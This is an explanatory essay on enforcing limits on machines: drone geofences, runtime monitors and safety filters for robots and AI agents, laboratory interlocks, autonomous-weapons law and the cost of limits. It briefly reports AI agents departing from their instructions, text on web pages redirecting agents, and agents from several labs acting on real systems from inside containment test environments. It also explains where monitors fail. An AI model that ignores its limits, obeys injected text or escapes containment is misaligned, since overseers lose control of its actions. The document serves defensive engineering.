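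DJI's main reason was that responsibility belongs to the operator. Moore reports in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the company also pointed out that it had introduced geofencing voluntarily, when consumer drones were new and rules were sparse. It also cited Remote ID, which has drones broadcast their identity so that the authorities can investigate violations. In a later defence, DJI wrote that its geofencing had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with geofencing that stopped drones from entering restricted airspace, whatever the company intended.

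Popular Science reported that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, warned that the change could have an "enormous impact", especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Enforced geofences help these pilots most, because they may otherwise fly into a restricted zone by mistake. Pilots who have studied the map will avoid an airport anyway, and determined offenders may find a way around the software. An alert helps a beginner only if they read and understand it.

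Remote ID is also a weak replacement for an enforced boundary, because it helps the authorities find a pilot after a violation rather than preventing the violation, as the geofence did. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) adds that users can switch Remote ID off on drones under 250 grams, which DJI's geofences previously kept out of restricted areas.

Days before the change, a small DJI drone had hit an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles and put it temporarily out of service. The collision shows that stray drones can be dangerous, but it is poor evidence about the new policy, because DJI still enforced its geofences at the time. Moore also notes that the aircraft's path appears to have stayed outside the temporary flight restrictions around the fires. If so, a geofence that followed the official map would have let the drone fly there.

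Some observers suspected retaliation, because the announcement came ten days after the US Department of Commerce took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied any political motive, and the earlier change in Europe supports its account. Comparing flights near airports before and after January 2025 would reveal more about safety than examining the company's motives.

In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission banned new sales of foreign-made drones on national security grounds, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*. The concern was espionage, not stray flights, and the ban does not restore enforced no-fly zones on drones people already own.

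## Making a limit hold when the agent errs

When DJI replaced its enforced no-fly zones with warnings, it left each pilot to decide whether to obey them. A company that only writes "stay inside the field" in an AI agent's instructions similarly relies on the agent to comply. The agent may misread the instruction, lose track of it or disregard it. A restriction blocks the forbidden action from outside the agent, whatever the agent decides.

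### Instructions and restrictions

Suppose a language model plans the weed robot's work, and the company has told it not to spray near the hedge. The model may take "near" to mean one metre when the farmer meant five. Late in a long job, it may give little weight to an instruction it received at the start. It may also spray along the hedge because its instructions tell it to clear every weed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that text on a web page or in a document can also redirect an agent that reads it.

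The same paper cites a 2025 study in which language-model agents operated an atomic-force microscope, an instrument that maps surfaces with a very fine probe. The agents sometimes departed from their instructions, a behavior the researchers called "sleepwalking". Models that answered questions about the subject well didn't always do the laboratory work well. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that describes its limits correctly will keep to them.

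IMDA prefers blocking an agent's access to a tool over instructing the agent not to use it, partly because different users tend to write such instructions differently, whereas a restriction built into the system is the same for everyone. One of its examples is the payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Separate, protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that fall outside it. The agent can still make mistakes within these bounds. For example, the transfer limit alone would not catch an overpayment to one employee offset by an underpayment to another.

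### The Simplex architecture

Blocking a payment is simple because nothing happens if the payment doesn't go through. A moving robot needs something to take over. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha described in 2001, engineers pair a capable controller that they cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can. *GURU* (2026) lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the design has three components. In the weed robot they would be:

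- **The capable controller:** learned software that steers, sets the speed and picks out weeds. It performs well but comes with no guarantee.
- **The simple controller:** a short program that closes the nozzle and brakes.
- **The monitor:** a program that decides which of the two controls the robot.

Many times a second, the monitor reads the robot's position and speed and predicts where the capable controller's next action would take the robot. It then calculates whether the simple controller could still stop the robot inside the field from there. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately.

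The monitor has to switch while recovery is still possible. At 5 m/s, the robot needs the 8.5-metre margin calculated earlier. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot covers half a metre between checks, so the monitor must switch when the boundary is 9 metres away.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the monitor can also return control to the capable controller once the machine has recovered. The weed company would want some margin here, as with the wind threshold, so the robot should be well inside the field before control returns.

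*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the two controllers do not need to do the same job. The simple controller cannot tell beet from weeds, and it does not have to. Engineers can therefore keep the robot in its field without verifying the learned software, as long as they verify the simple controller and the monitor.

But there must be a safe action to switch to. A field robot can usually stop, whereas an aircraft must keep flying. Engineers also need to know from which positions and speeds the simple controller can recover. If they underestimate that range, the monitor will interrupt work that was safe, and if they overestimate it, the monitor will switch too late.

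### Control barrier functions

With Simplex, the robot drives at full speed until the simple controller brakes hard. A *control barrier function* can make it slow down gradually instead. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. For the field boundary, *h* can be the remaining distance. They then restrict how fast *h* may shrink. In its simplest form, the rule is:

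rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*

Here *k* is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly far from the boundary, where *h* is large, but not to fall at all at the boundary, where *h* is zero.

Suppose *k* is 0.5 per second and the robot drives straight at the boundary. Its top permitted speed is 0.5 times the remaining distance, which is 4 m/s at 8 metres, 2 m/s at 4 metres and 0.5 m/s at 1 metre. If it always drives as fast as the rule allows, it halves the distance about every 1.4 seconds and never reaches the boundary.

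A program called a *safety filter* applies the rule by changing the agent's command as little as possible. If the agent commands a speed of 5 m/s at 8 metres from the boundary, the filter reduces it to 4 m/s. If the agent commands 3 m/s, or motion parallel to the boundary, the filter doesn't change the command.

The engineers must choose a *k* low enough for the robot's brakes. With a *k* of 0.5, a robot at 5 m/s starts slowing 10 metres from the boundary and must at first brake at 2.5 m/s², the most the weed robot can do on dry ground. If wet soil halves that braking rate, the robot can no longer follow the rule and would need all 10 metres to stop, leaving no margin for its reaction time or an error in its position. With a *k* of 0.25, it would start slowing at 20 metres and could follow the rule even in the wet.

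### Tests on aircraft and robots

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter of this kind on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Like Simplex, the filter relies on a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It continually calculates whether the turn would still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the aircraft nears the point where the turn would no longer be enough, the filter blends more of the turn into the pilot's commands.

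In five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The filter kept the aircraft inside a geofence and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, but the aircraft exceeded its upper load limit of 4 g by fractions of a g because it responded to commands in a more complicated way than the researchers' model assumed. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

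The filter held its geofence and altitude limits against an operator who was trying to defeat it, which is a harder test than ordinary flying. But the operator was a person rather than an AI, and there were only 14 test points. Even if all 14 had been independent tests of the same limit, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Singletary also heads a company that develops such filters for sale.

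In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) rolled balls at a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They compared a filter that plans a short path ahead, a filter that only corrects each command as it comes, and the two in sequence. The table shows how often the robots avoided the balls.

| Test | Planning filter | Instant filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, one ball at 1 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
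| Four-legged robot, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot, two balls at 1 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Four-legged robot, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The instant filter failed partly because it did not look ahead and its model of motion left out how fast the robot could move. It could therefore command a sidestep the robot could not make in time. Every rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten trials per test, so small differences mean little.

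Filters can also restrain learned software. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested one on vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Collisions fell from 66% of runs to 27%, and the task completion rate did not change significantly. The remaining collision rate is still too high for a company to rely on the filter alone to keep a robot away from people.

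### What the guarantees assume

A proof that a filter works applies to a mathematical description of the machine, so it holds only as far as the description matches the real machine. One of its assumptions is that the sensors are correct. If the weed robot calculates that it is 8 metres from the boundary when it is really 5, the filter will allow 4 m/s instead of 2.5.

The description must also predict the machine's movements correctly. The F-16 researchers treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. Engineers usually add a margin to absorb such errors. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) reports three flights by a drone that was supposed to keep its centre at least 35 centimetres from any obstacle. In one flight, its centre came within 25 centimetres of an obstacle, leaving 3 centimetres between the obstacle and the drone's edge. *Learning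 Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer applies once a machine is outside its calculated safe region. The paper's ground robot also left its region briefly, but it completed all ten obstacle courses, compared with seven for the best planner without a filter.

The monitor can also fail together with the agent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what engineers must check before they treat the two as independent, including shared sensors, power, processors and memory. If the weed robot's agent and monitor use the same satellite receiver, one false signal gives both the wrong position. A second copy of the monitor would not help, because it would have the same software faults. *GURU* notes that nuclear engineering's established defence is to use components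 of different designs. The weed company could give the monitor its own position sensor, such as one that detects a cable buried along the boundary.

The barrier around an agent can have gaps that nobody has noticed. In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories acted on real systems from test environments meant to contain them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reports that Anthropic's agents were among them. Companies therefore have to test the barrier as well as the agent's behaviour inside it.

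### Limits that are hard to measure

All of these methods need a limit that the machine can calculate from measurements. "Stay inside the field" works because the machine can measure its distance to the field's boundary. "Do not harm the crop" is much harder because the monitor would have to identify which plants are beet, a judgement the company does not trust the agent to make. If the monitor used the same kind of image recognition as the agent, it could make the same mistakes.

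The company could substitute a rule based on something measurable. If the seed drill recorded where it placed each beet seed, the monitor could keep the nozzle shut within 3 centimetres of those points. This rule does not depend on recognising plants, but the robot would have to measure its position to within about a centimetre, instead of a metre. The nozzle would also miss any weed growing right next to a beet.

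*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) argues that engineers can prove a limit safe only if they fully know how the system behaves. It describes two weaker options. A circuit breaker needs no model of the system and stops it at a fixed threshold, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far. With a *dynamic safety envelope*, software looks for unusual behaviour and people adjust the limits as circumstances change. They can do this at their own pace because they don't have to approve each action.

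For example, if the weed robot normally sprays one plant in 20, a circuit breaker could stop it once it has sprayed more than 10 of the last 50. That would catch a robot that had begun to treat every beet as a weed. But it would also stop a robot in a very weedy patch, and miss one that sprayed the usual number of plants but chose the wrong ones. With a dynamic envelope, the supervisor could look at the weedy patch and raise the threshold there. Manheim knew of no working system of this kind in 2018 and presented the idea as a stopgap.

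IMDA accepts that some risks are hard to define through fixed rules, and that a second AI model may then be the most effective safeguard. Such a model can recognise harm that nobody has formally defined, but it does not give the company the guarantee that a simple, verified monitor provides.

### Language models that plan for robots

Many robots now use a language model to break an instruction into steps, which a lower-level controller carries out. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 models on 1,044 planning tasks. In their example, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe.

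The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for about 28%. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the safest model overall, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was dangerous.

These figures do not measure how often models disobey, because the researchers deliberately withheld the rules about which actions counted as dangerous. The task descriptions did include facts such as the child's presence. The researchers also chose tasks that a panel of models had found difficult, and they ran the commercial models in November 2025, so newer ones may do better. However, models that planned better were not much more cautious. Among 18 open models of increasing size, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share of plans that avoided danger ranged only from 38% to 57%.

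A runtime monitor could prevent these dangers only if someone had written a rule about knives and children and the robot detected the child.

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) study rules stated in the prompt, such as never placing a block on a fragile one. They explain that a language model writes its plan as a sequence and does not inherently work out the situation each step would create, so it can break a rule in its prompt. Conventional plan-checking software works through each step, and the researchers used it to train a model that planned more safely than much larger commercial ones. However, they claim a guarantee only when a separate system checks the model's plans.

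The weed company could use such a checker to reject any plan that leaves the field or includes a 501st spray before a review. It could also count the rejected plans to find out how often its planner breaks stated rules. That count would be more useful than the 28% figure, which concerns rules that the models were never given.

### Laboratory equipment

Language models can also run laboratory equipment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that designed and carried out chemistry experiments. People set its research goals and restricted its tools, and the study covered only six tasks, far too few to reveal rare hazards.

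An instruction such as "run the experiment" leaves out safety limits, such as how much of a chemical is too much or which faults should make everyone leave the room. Laboratories can build some of these limits into their equipment with *interlocks*, devices that prevent an action unless a condition holds. For example, a centrifuge with an interlock will not spin while its lid is open, whichever model sends the command.

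In August 2026 Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to operate laboratory and manufacturing equipment. It lets each device describe its safety limits to the agent, but it cannot check whether those limits are correct. If someone enters 90°C for a vessel that is safe only up to 60°C, the software will enforce the wrong limit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore calls for separate hardware interlocks and an emergency stop that does not depend on the model.

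The paper also recommends testing in stages. Developers first test the agent on recorded or simulated data, then on real equipment with harmless materials and conservative limits. Next, experts supervise restricted procedures, with stopping conditions fixed in advance. Developers then deliberately introduce faults, such as sensors that disagree. They should let the agent run unattended for longer or use more devices only after these stages. The weed company could follow the same order by filling the tank with dyed water before using herbicide.

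At every stage, someone has to check what happened without relying on the agent's own account. A faulty instrument can also give a plausible but wrong reading. Suppose an agent tells a pump to add 50 millilitres of water to a flask, and the pump reports that it has done so. A balance under the flask should show an increase of 50 grams. If it shows an increase of 65 grams, an interlock connected to the balance can shut off the pump until a person finds out why.

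## Combined limits in autonomous weapons

Nobody can undo a missile strike, so people who use weapons that choose their own targets have to do most of their oversight before the weapon acts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation, argues that they can do this only if several things are limited at once: where the weapon operates, how long it runs, how many strikes it makes, what types of target it attacks and whether civilians are present.

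The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once a person has activated it. Its sensors measure signals such as heat, shape, movement or radar returns, and it strikes when the measurements match a general description of a target, called a *target profile*. The weapon doesn't need AI, so a landmine that explodes when someone steps on it fits the definition. The definition excludes missiles that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen and remotely controlled drones whose operators decide when to fire.

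### The ICRC's argument

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, contains three rules that matter most here:

- **Distinction:** forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. They may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds.
- **Proportionality:** forces may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
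- **Precautions:** forces must do everything feasible to spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

The ICRC starts from the view that people must make these judgements and remain accountable for them. Someone who fires a guided missile at a particular radar can judge that radar, and whatever is next to it, at that moment. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge every possible strike before activating the weapon. This judgement must cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for changes the user can reasonably foresee.

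Suppose a commander wants a weapon that attacks troop carriers to search a valley for six hours. She has to consider every vehicle that might drive through the valley in that time and resemble a troop carrier, as well as the people who might be near it. If buses full of evacuees may arrive in the fourth hour, she should not activate the weapon for six hours, but she might for three. The ICRC argues that such a judgement is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. It proposes a treaty that would:

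- restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars;
- limit how long and over what area the weapon operates;
- limit the number of strikes, much as an action budget does;
- allow the weapon only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- require, as far as feasible, that a person can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, and otherwise that the weapon can destroy or disable itself.

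The restriction to objects that are military by nature matters because other objects can gain or lose their military role while the weapon is searching. A civilian truck becomes a lawful target when soldiers use it to reach the front, and stops being one when they give it back. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine, but a weapon that looks for utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

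Limits on area and time do not solve this problem when the targets are people, because a soldier can become a protected person within seconds. To a sensor, someone laying down a rifle to surrender may look like someone preparing to fire it. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also wants to ban weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The second ban would probably cover weapons that keep learning after activation, since they could begin to strike in circumstances the commander never considered.

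States disagree about what counts as a single attack. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so every strike must be lawful. Some states, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom, assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a common purpose, such as destroying the radars of one air-defence system. Assessing the attack as a whole makes proportionality easier to satisfy, but it doesn't help a commander who cannot tell whether her weapon will strike a radar or a civilian bus.

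A requirement to judge "every possible strike" also can't be applied strictly in practice, because any weapon can malfunction. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses a more workable standard, under which the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects. It calls for combining three kinds of control. People can restrict the weapon itself, for example its targets and running time. They can also keep civilians out of its surroundings, and arrange to supervise it and intervene.

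### Close-in defences, loitering munitions and landmines

According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons already work under several of these limits. They generally attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, while an operator watches. Close-in defences, which automatically shoot down missiles and other projectiles, are an example. A loitering munition circles an area until it detects a target, then dives into the target, and some models select the target themselves. Landmines are much older, and armies have used them with far fewer restrictions.

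| Limit | Supervised close-in defence | Self-targeting loitering munition | Anti-personnel landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The surroundings of the ship, vehicle or base it protects | The search area its user sets | The spot where someone laid it |
| Duration | As long as the operator leaves it on | Until its fuel or battery runs out, at most | Often years, unless it disables itself |
| Number of strikes | Many | Usually one | One |
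| Type of target | Incoming projectiles | Whatever matches its profile, such as a radar | Anyone who triggers it |
| Civilians | Users can often keep them away | Depends on the search area | May walk in unless someone fences the area |
| Supervision | An operator can cancel or suspend an attack | Possible if the model has a working link | None after laying |

The landmine has the tightest limits in the table on area and number of strikes. It never moves and explodes only once, whereas a close-in defence can fire at many targets in a row. But nothing limits who triggers the mine or when. If a farmer returns to the field after the soldiers leave and steps on the mine, it will explode. A fixed location therefore does little to make a weapon's effects foreseeable when the weapon has no time limit and nobody supervises it.

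The comparison isn't a clean test of the limits, partly because armies have laid mines in large numbers. Each mine is limited to one strike, so a field of 5,000 mines can strike 5,000 times.

States have tried to add limits to mines. In 1907 they agreed that certain contact mines at sea must become harmless once the user loses control of them. A 1996 protocol required measures such as fences and monitoring around landmines and limited how long some of them could work. A year later, most states banned anti-personnel mines, which suggests that they did not trust fences and timers to make up for a trigger that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Mines designed to be set off by vehicles remain legal under restrictions.

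### How the limits depend on one another

An autonomous weapon can be far more dangerous to civilians in a small, crowded area than in a large, nearly empty one. Suppose a weapon that searches for troop carriers mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles for a troop carrier. In one square kilometre of a town where 3,000 civilian vehicles pass in an hour, it would misidentify about three. In 400 square kilometres of desert where two pass in an hour, it would misidentify 0.002 on average, so the weapon is 1,500 times as dangerous in the town.

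Limiting the weapon to one strike would prevent the second and third mistakes in the town. But there would still be about a 95% chance that at least one civilian vehicle matched the profile within the hour, so if no real troop carrier appeared first, the one permitted strike would almost certainly target a civilian vehicle. A limit on the number of strikes caps the total harm but does not make any particular strike lawful. It gives the commander some help in judging beforehand, because she does not have to consider how the scene might change after the first strike, for example if people come to help the wounded.

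The large area is safer only if it is empty, and somebody has to check that it is. If a reconnaissance drone can search one square kilometre a minute, it needs almost seven hours to cover the desert, and by then its first pictures are almost seven hours old. A smaller area is faster to check, so a limit on area makes it easier to enforce the limit on civilian presence.

A limit on duration helps for a similar reason. If the chance of a civilian entering an empty area is 1% in any hour, it is about 21% over a day and more than 99.9% over a month, so the commander's judgement becomes less reliable the longer the weapon is active. The same is true of area, according to the ICRC, because circumstances are more likely to change in a larger one.

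These limits mostly help people judge whether to activate a weapon, and do less to help them intervene afterwards. A missile detected 6 kilometres from a ship and flying at 300 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds. An operator can switch the defence off if a friendly aircraft appears on the screen, but has little time to study each target. Even a supervised weapon therefore depends heavily on judgements made in advance. People can decide more carefully whether to switch the defence on, and a narrow target profile makes that decision easier.

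A timer that disables the weapon partly replaces an operator. It ends the danger at a known time, but it cannot respond if a school bus arrives before then. The ICRC therefore holds that a timer does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. If a commander could achieve the same aim with a weapon that someone can call off, the law may require her to choose that weapon.

### The case against new fixed limits

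Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Some governments consider existing law sufficient. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its position in September 2026, shortly before a group of government experts adopted a report on the subject. It said the report's references to human control and judgement set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon. In its view, a weapon may perform autonomous functions within "mission parameters" that a person has already authorised. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

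Türkiye and the ICRC disagree more about who should set the limits than about the limits themselves. A person who authorises mission parameters can specify an area, a time and a type of target. The ICRC also accepts that rigorous legal reviews of new weapons, which many states must already carry out, should lead to many of the limits it proposes. It wants a treaty because states disagree about which limits the existing rules require. Türkiye's statement is evidence of that disagreement. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains much of the law the ICRC relies on. It also did not accept that the duties in the experts' text are settled customary law, which would bind it even though it has not joined the treaty.

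The United States likewise relies on military procedures. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires tests to show that a weapon either completes its engagements within a time that fits the commander's intentions or terminates them. Cherry (2021), a US Marine Corps officer who served in the American delegation to the Geneva talks, applies the existing rules to autonomous weapons and discusses the joint targeting process, by which US forces select and approve targets. A commander can use such procedures to set different limits for the open sea and a harbour, but can also loosen those limits when a battle is going badly.

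The ICRC's proposal also leaves commanders free to choose how many hours or square kilometres suit an operation. It is more rigid about targets and civilians, and these limits could reduce military usefulness the most. Suppose an enemy moves ammunition in ordinary trucks along a desert road with no civilians nearby. Striking the trucks might satisfy all three existing rules, but the proposal would forbid an autonomous weapon from doing so because a truck is not military by nature. An enemy could also protect its tanks from autonomous weapons by parking them beside a village. The commander would then need a weapon for which a person selects the target, which might be slower or expose her troops.

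Human supervision of a distant weapon also depends on a communications link, which an enemy can jam. If the weapon stops searching whenever it loses the link, jamming is enough to defeat it, but if it carries on, nobody can call it off. Armed forces that expect jamming therefore have a strong reason to want weapons that work without supervision.

The ICRC's proposal partly allows for this, since it requires supervision only as far as feasible and otherwise accepts a self-destruct mechanism. But without supervision, the commander relies entirely on the judgement she made at activation, so the other limits need to be tighter. A ten-minute search for warships in an empty stretch of sea might be acceptable without a link, but a six-hour search of a valley with a road through it probably would not be.

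### The Geneva texts of 2026

The expert group had been working on such limits for some time. Article 36 (2025), an organisation that campaigns for controls on weapons, quotes a draft that would limit the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope, and scale of the operation". By 18 December 2025, the expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) was more specific about scale. It says states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The draft presents these restrictions as a way to make the weapon's effects foreseeable, which is close to the ICRC's reasoning.

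It was weaker than the ICRC's proposal in other respects. Before the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) asked for two additions: a ban on weapons that target people directly and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. Without that restriction, a limit on target types could still permit a target profile for utility trucks.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group's text defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text, and the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, and the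 predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. Human Rights Watch does not mention area, duration or number of strikes among the deletions, though its list may be incomplete.

The loss of "predictability" matters because a commander who confines a weapon to one valley for one hour can foresee its effects only if she also knows how it behaves there. Existing law may still require that knowledge, as the ICRC argues, but that requirement is no longer explicit in the report.

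The chair also explained that whether the definition covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon that selects targets from a general category, such as all tanks, falls within the definition. The chair distinguished such a category from a specific group of targets that military personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. CNAS (2021), an American defence think tank, describes a missile designed to release six submunitions, each of which would search for armoured vehicles within a group that a person had selected. The weapon would apparently fall outside the definition if that group were a particular tank column, but it would fall inside if the submunitions searched a region for any tanks they could find.

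The report was a compromise that did not commit states to a treaty. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, the chair says he removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for going further.

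States considered the report at the convention's review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, and Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate. Any of the convention's 128 parties could block the proposal, because the convention decides by consensus. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaama Press in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Anews reports that the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

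The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating one. It pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations. A large majority wants binding rules, but the consensus rule lets a few military powers block them in this forum. Until states agree on an instrument, existing law applies, and each state decides which limits on area, duration and number of strikes that law requires.

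The expert group will also have to decide how exact the limits should be. Neither the ICRC's proposal nor the December draft gives a maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions shows that states can agree on a figure. Among other conditions, a weapon is exempt from that ban only if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target object. Inspectors can count submunitions, but one maximum area could hardly suit both a harbour and an ocean. A treaty could instead require commanders to set and record figures for each operation. Investigators could then compare a strike with those figures.

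## What limits cost in usefulness

A limit can make a weeding robot easier to oversee but less worth buying. The company that uses the robot may lose the work it isn't allowed to do, lose time while it waits, and pay more in wages for supervision. A limit can also leave a dangerous job to people when a machine would do it more safely. The company should measure these four drawbacks separately, because it can easily reduce one by increasing another.

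### Measuring the costs

If the wind is above 15 km/h for 120 of the season's 400 working hours, the wind rule forbids spraying 30% of the time. But if the fields need only 200 hours of spraying, the robot can do all of it in calmer weather, and the rule causes only some delay. Counting forbidden hours exaggerates how much the rule reduces the robot's usefulness. It is better to record each job the robot was not allowed to do and whether the robot did it later, a worker did it, or nobody did. The record should also include land lost to safety margins.

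The robot's log can show how much time it loses to stops. A robot that sprays for 100 minutes and then waits 33 minutes for a full review is idle for a quarter of the time. If the reviewer checks only 45 photographs, which takes 3 minutes, the idle time drops to about 3%. The log has to record the reason for each stop, or the company will confuse waiting for a reviewer with waiting for the wind to drop.

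At a wage of $30 an hour, the 33-minute review costs $16.50, or 3.3 cents a spray. The company also pays for the time a supervisor spends waiting for requests. There is more of this waiting time if the company has to staff for sudden surges, as remote assistance for driverless cars requires.

The hardest loss to measure is the harm that continues because a limit keeps out a safer machine. The estimate is the difference between the human and machine rates of harm, multiplied by the amount of work the limit leaves to people. If workers with hand sprayers suffer 5 injuries per 10,000 hours and robots cause 1, a rule that keeps 20,000 hours of spraying manual leads to 8 extra injuries. The two rates must come from similar work. This is often a problem, since a machine's rate may be low only because it works within limits.

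### Closed sites and open cities

Keeping driverless vehicles within a boundary reduces their usefulness very little in a mine, where haul trucks carry rock from a digger to a crusher on the same site. The same is true in a port, where container carriers shuttle between the quay and the storage yard. A taxi passenger, however, chooses both ends of the trip, and the company loses the trip if either end is outside its area.

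If each end of a trip independently has a 70% chance of being inside the service area, the company can serve 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of trips. In practice the two ends are not independent, since many people travel mostly within their own part of town. With the same 70% at each end, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how starting points and destinations pair up. A robot that delivers from a shop inside the area does better than a taxi. One end of its trip is always inside, so it can reach 70% of addresses.

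The shape of the area matters as well as its size. Suppose the company has two separate zones, each with 35% of starting points and destinations, and its cars may not drive between them. Under the same assumption of independence, it can serve only 24.5% of trips, half as many as with one connected area.

Banning a robotaxi from certain roads can also lose it trips that begin and end inside its service area. A 30-kilometre trip takes 20 minutes on a freeway at 90 km/h and 45 minutes on city streets at 40 km/h. Some passengers will choose another taxi, and each car will complete fewer trips in a day. Waymo accepted these losses when it withdrew its cars from freeways.

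| Setting | Work lost to an area limit | Other likely costs of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Almost none | Stopping trucks when people enter |
| Port | Little | Handing containers over to lorries with human drivers |
| Farm | Little within a field, more if fields lie across a public road | Keeping workers away or paying someone to stand by |
| Delivery from a shop | Every address outside the area | Waiting for help at obstacles |
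| Taxi | Every trip with either end outside the area | Detours and remote assistants |

Mines can measure output in tonnes moved per truck per day, but a rise in output doesn't show how much work the limits on driverless trucks prevent. Suppose a truck with a driver works 20 hours a day, after breaks, shift changes and refuelling. A driverless truck could work 22.5 hours, but loses an hour because it has to stop whenever people enter its area. The mine gains 1.5 hours per truck, or 7.5%, but would have gained 2.5 hours without the limit. To measure that lost hour, the mine has to record why its trucks stopped.

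### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo gave up trips so that it could remove the driver early. It opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cites the company's own mileage figures. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco the figure rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. The restricted start did not prevent rapid growth, although these figures don't show that growth would have been slower without the restrictions.

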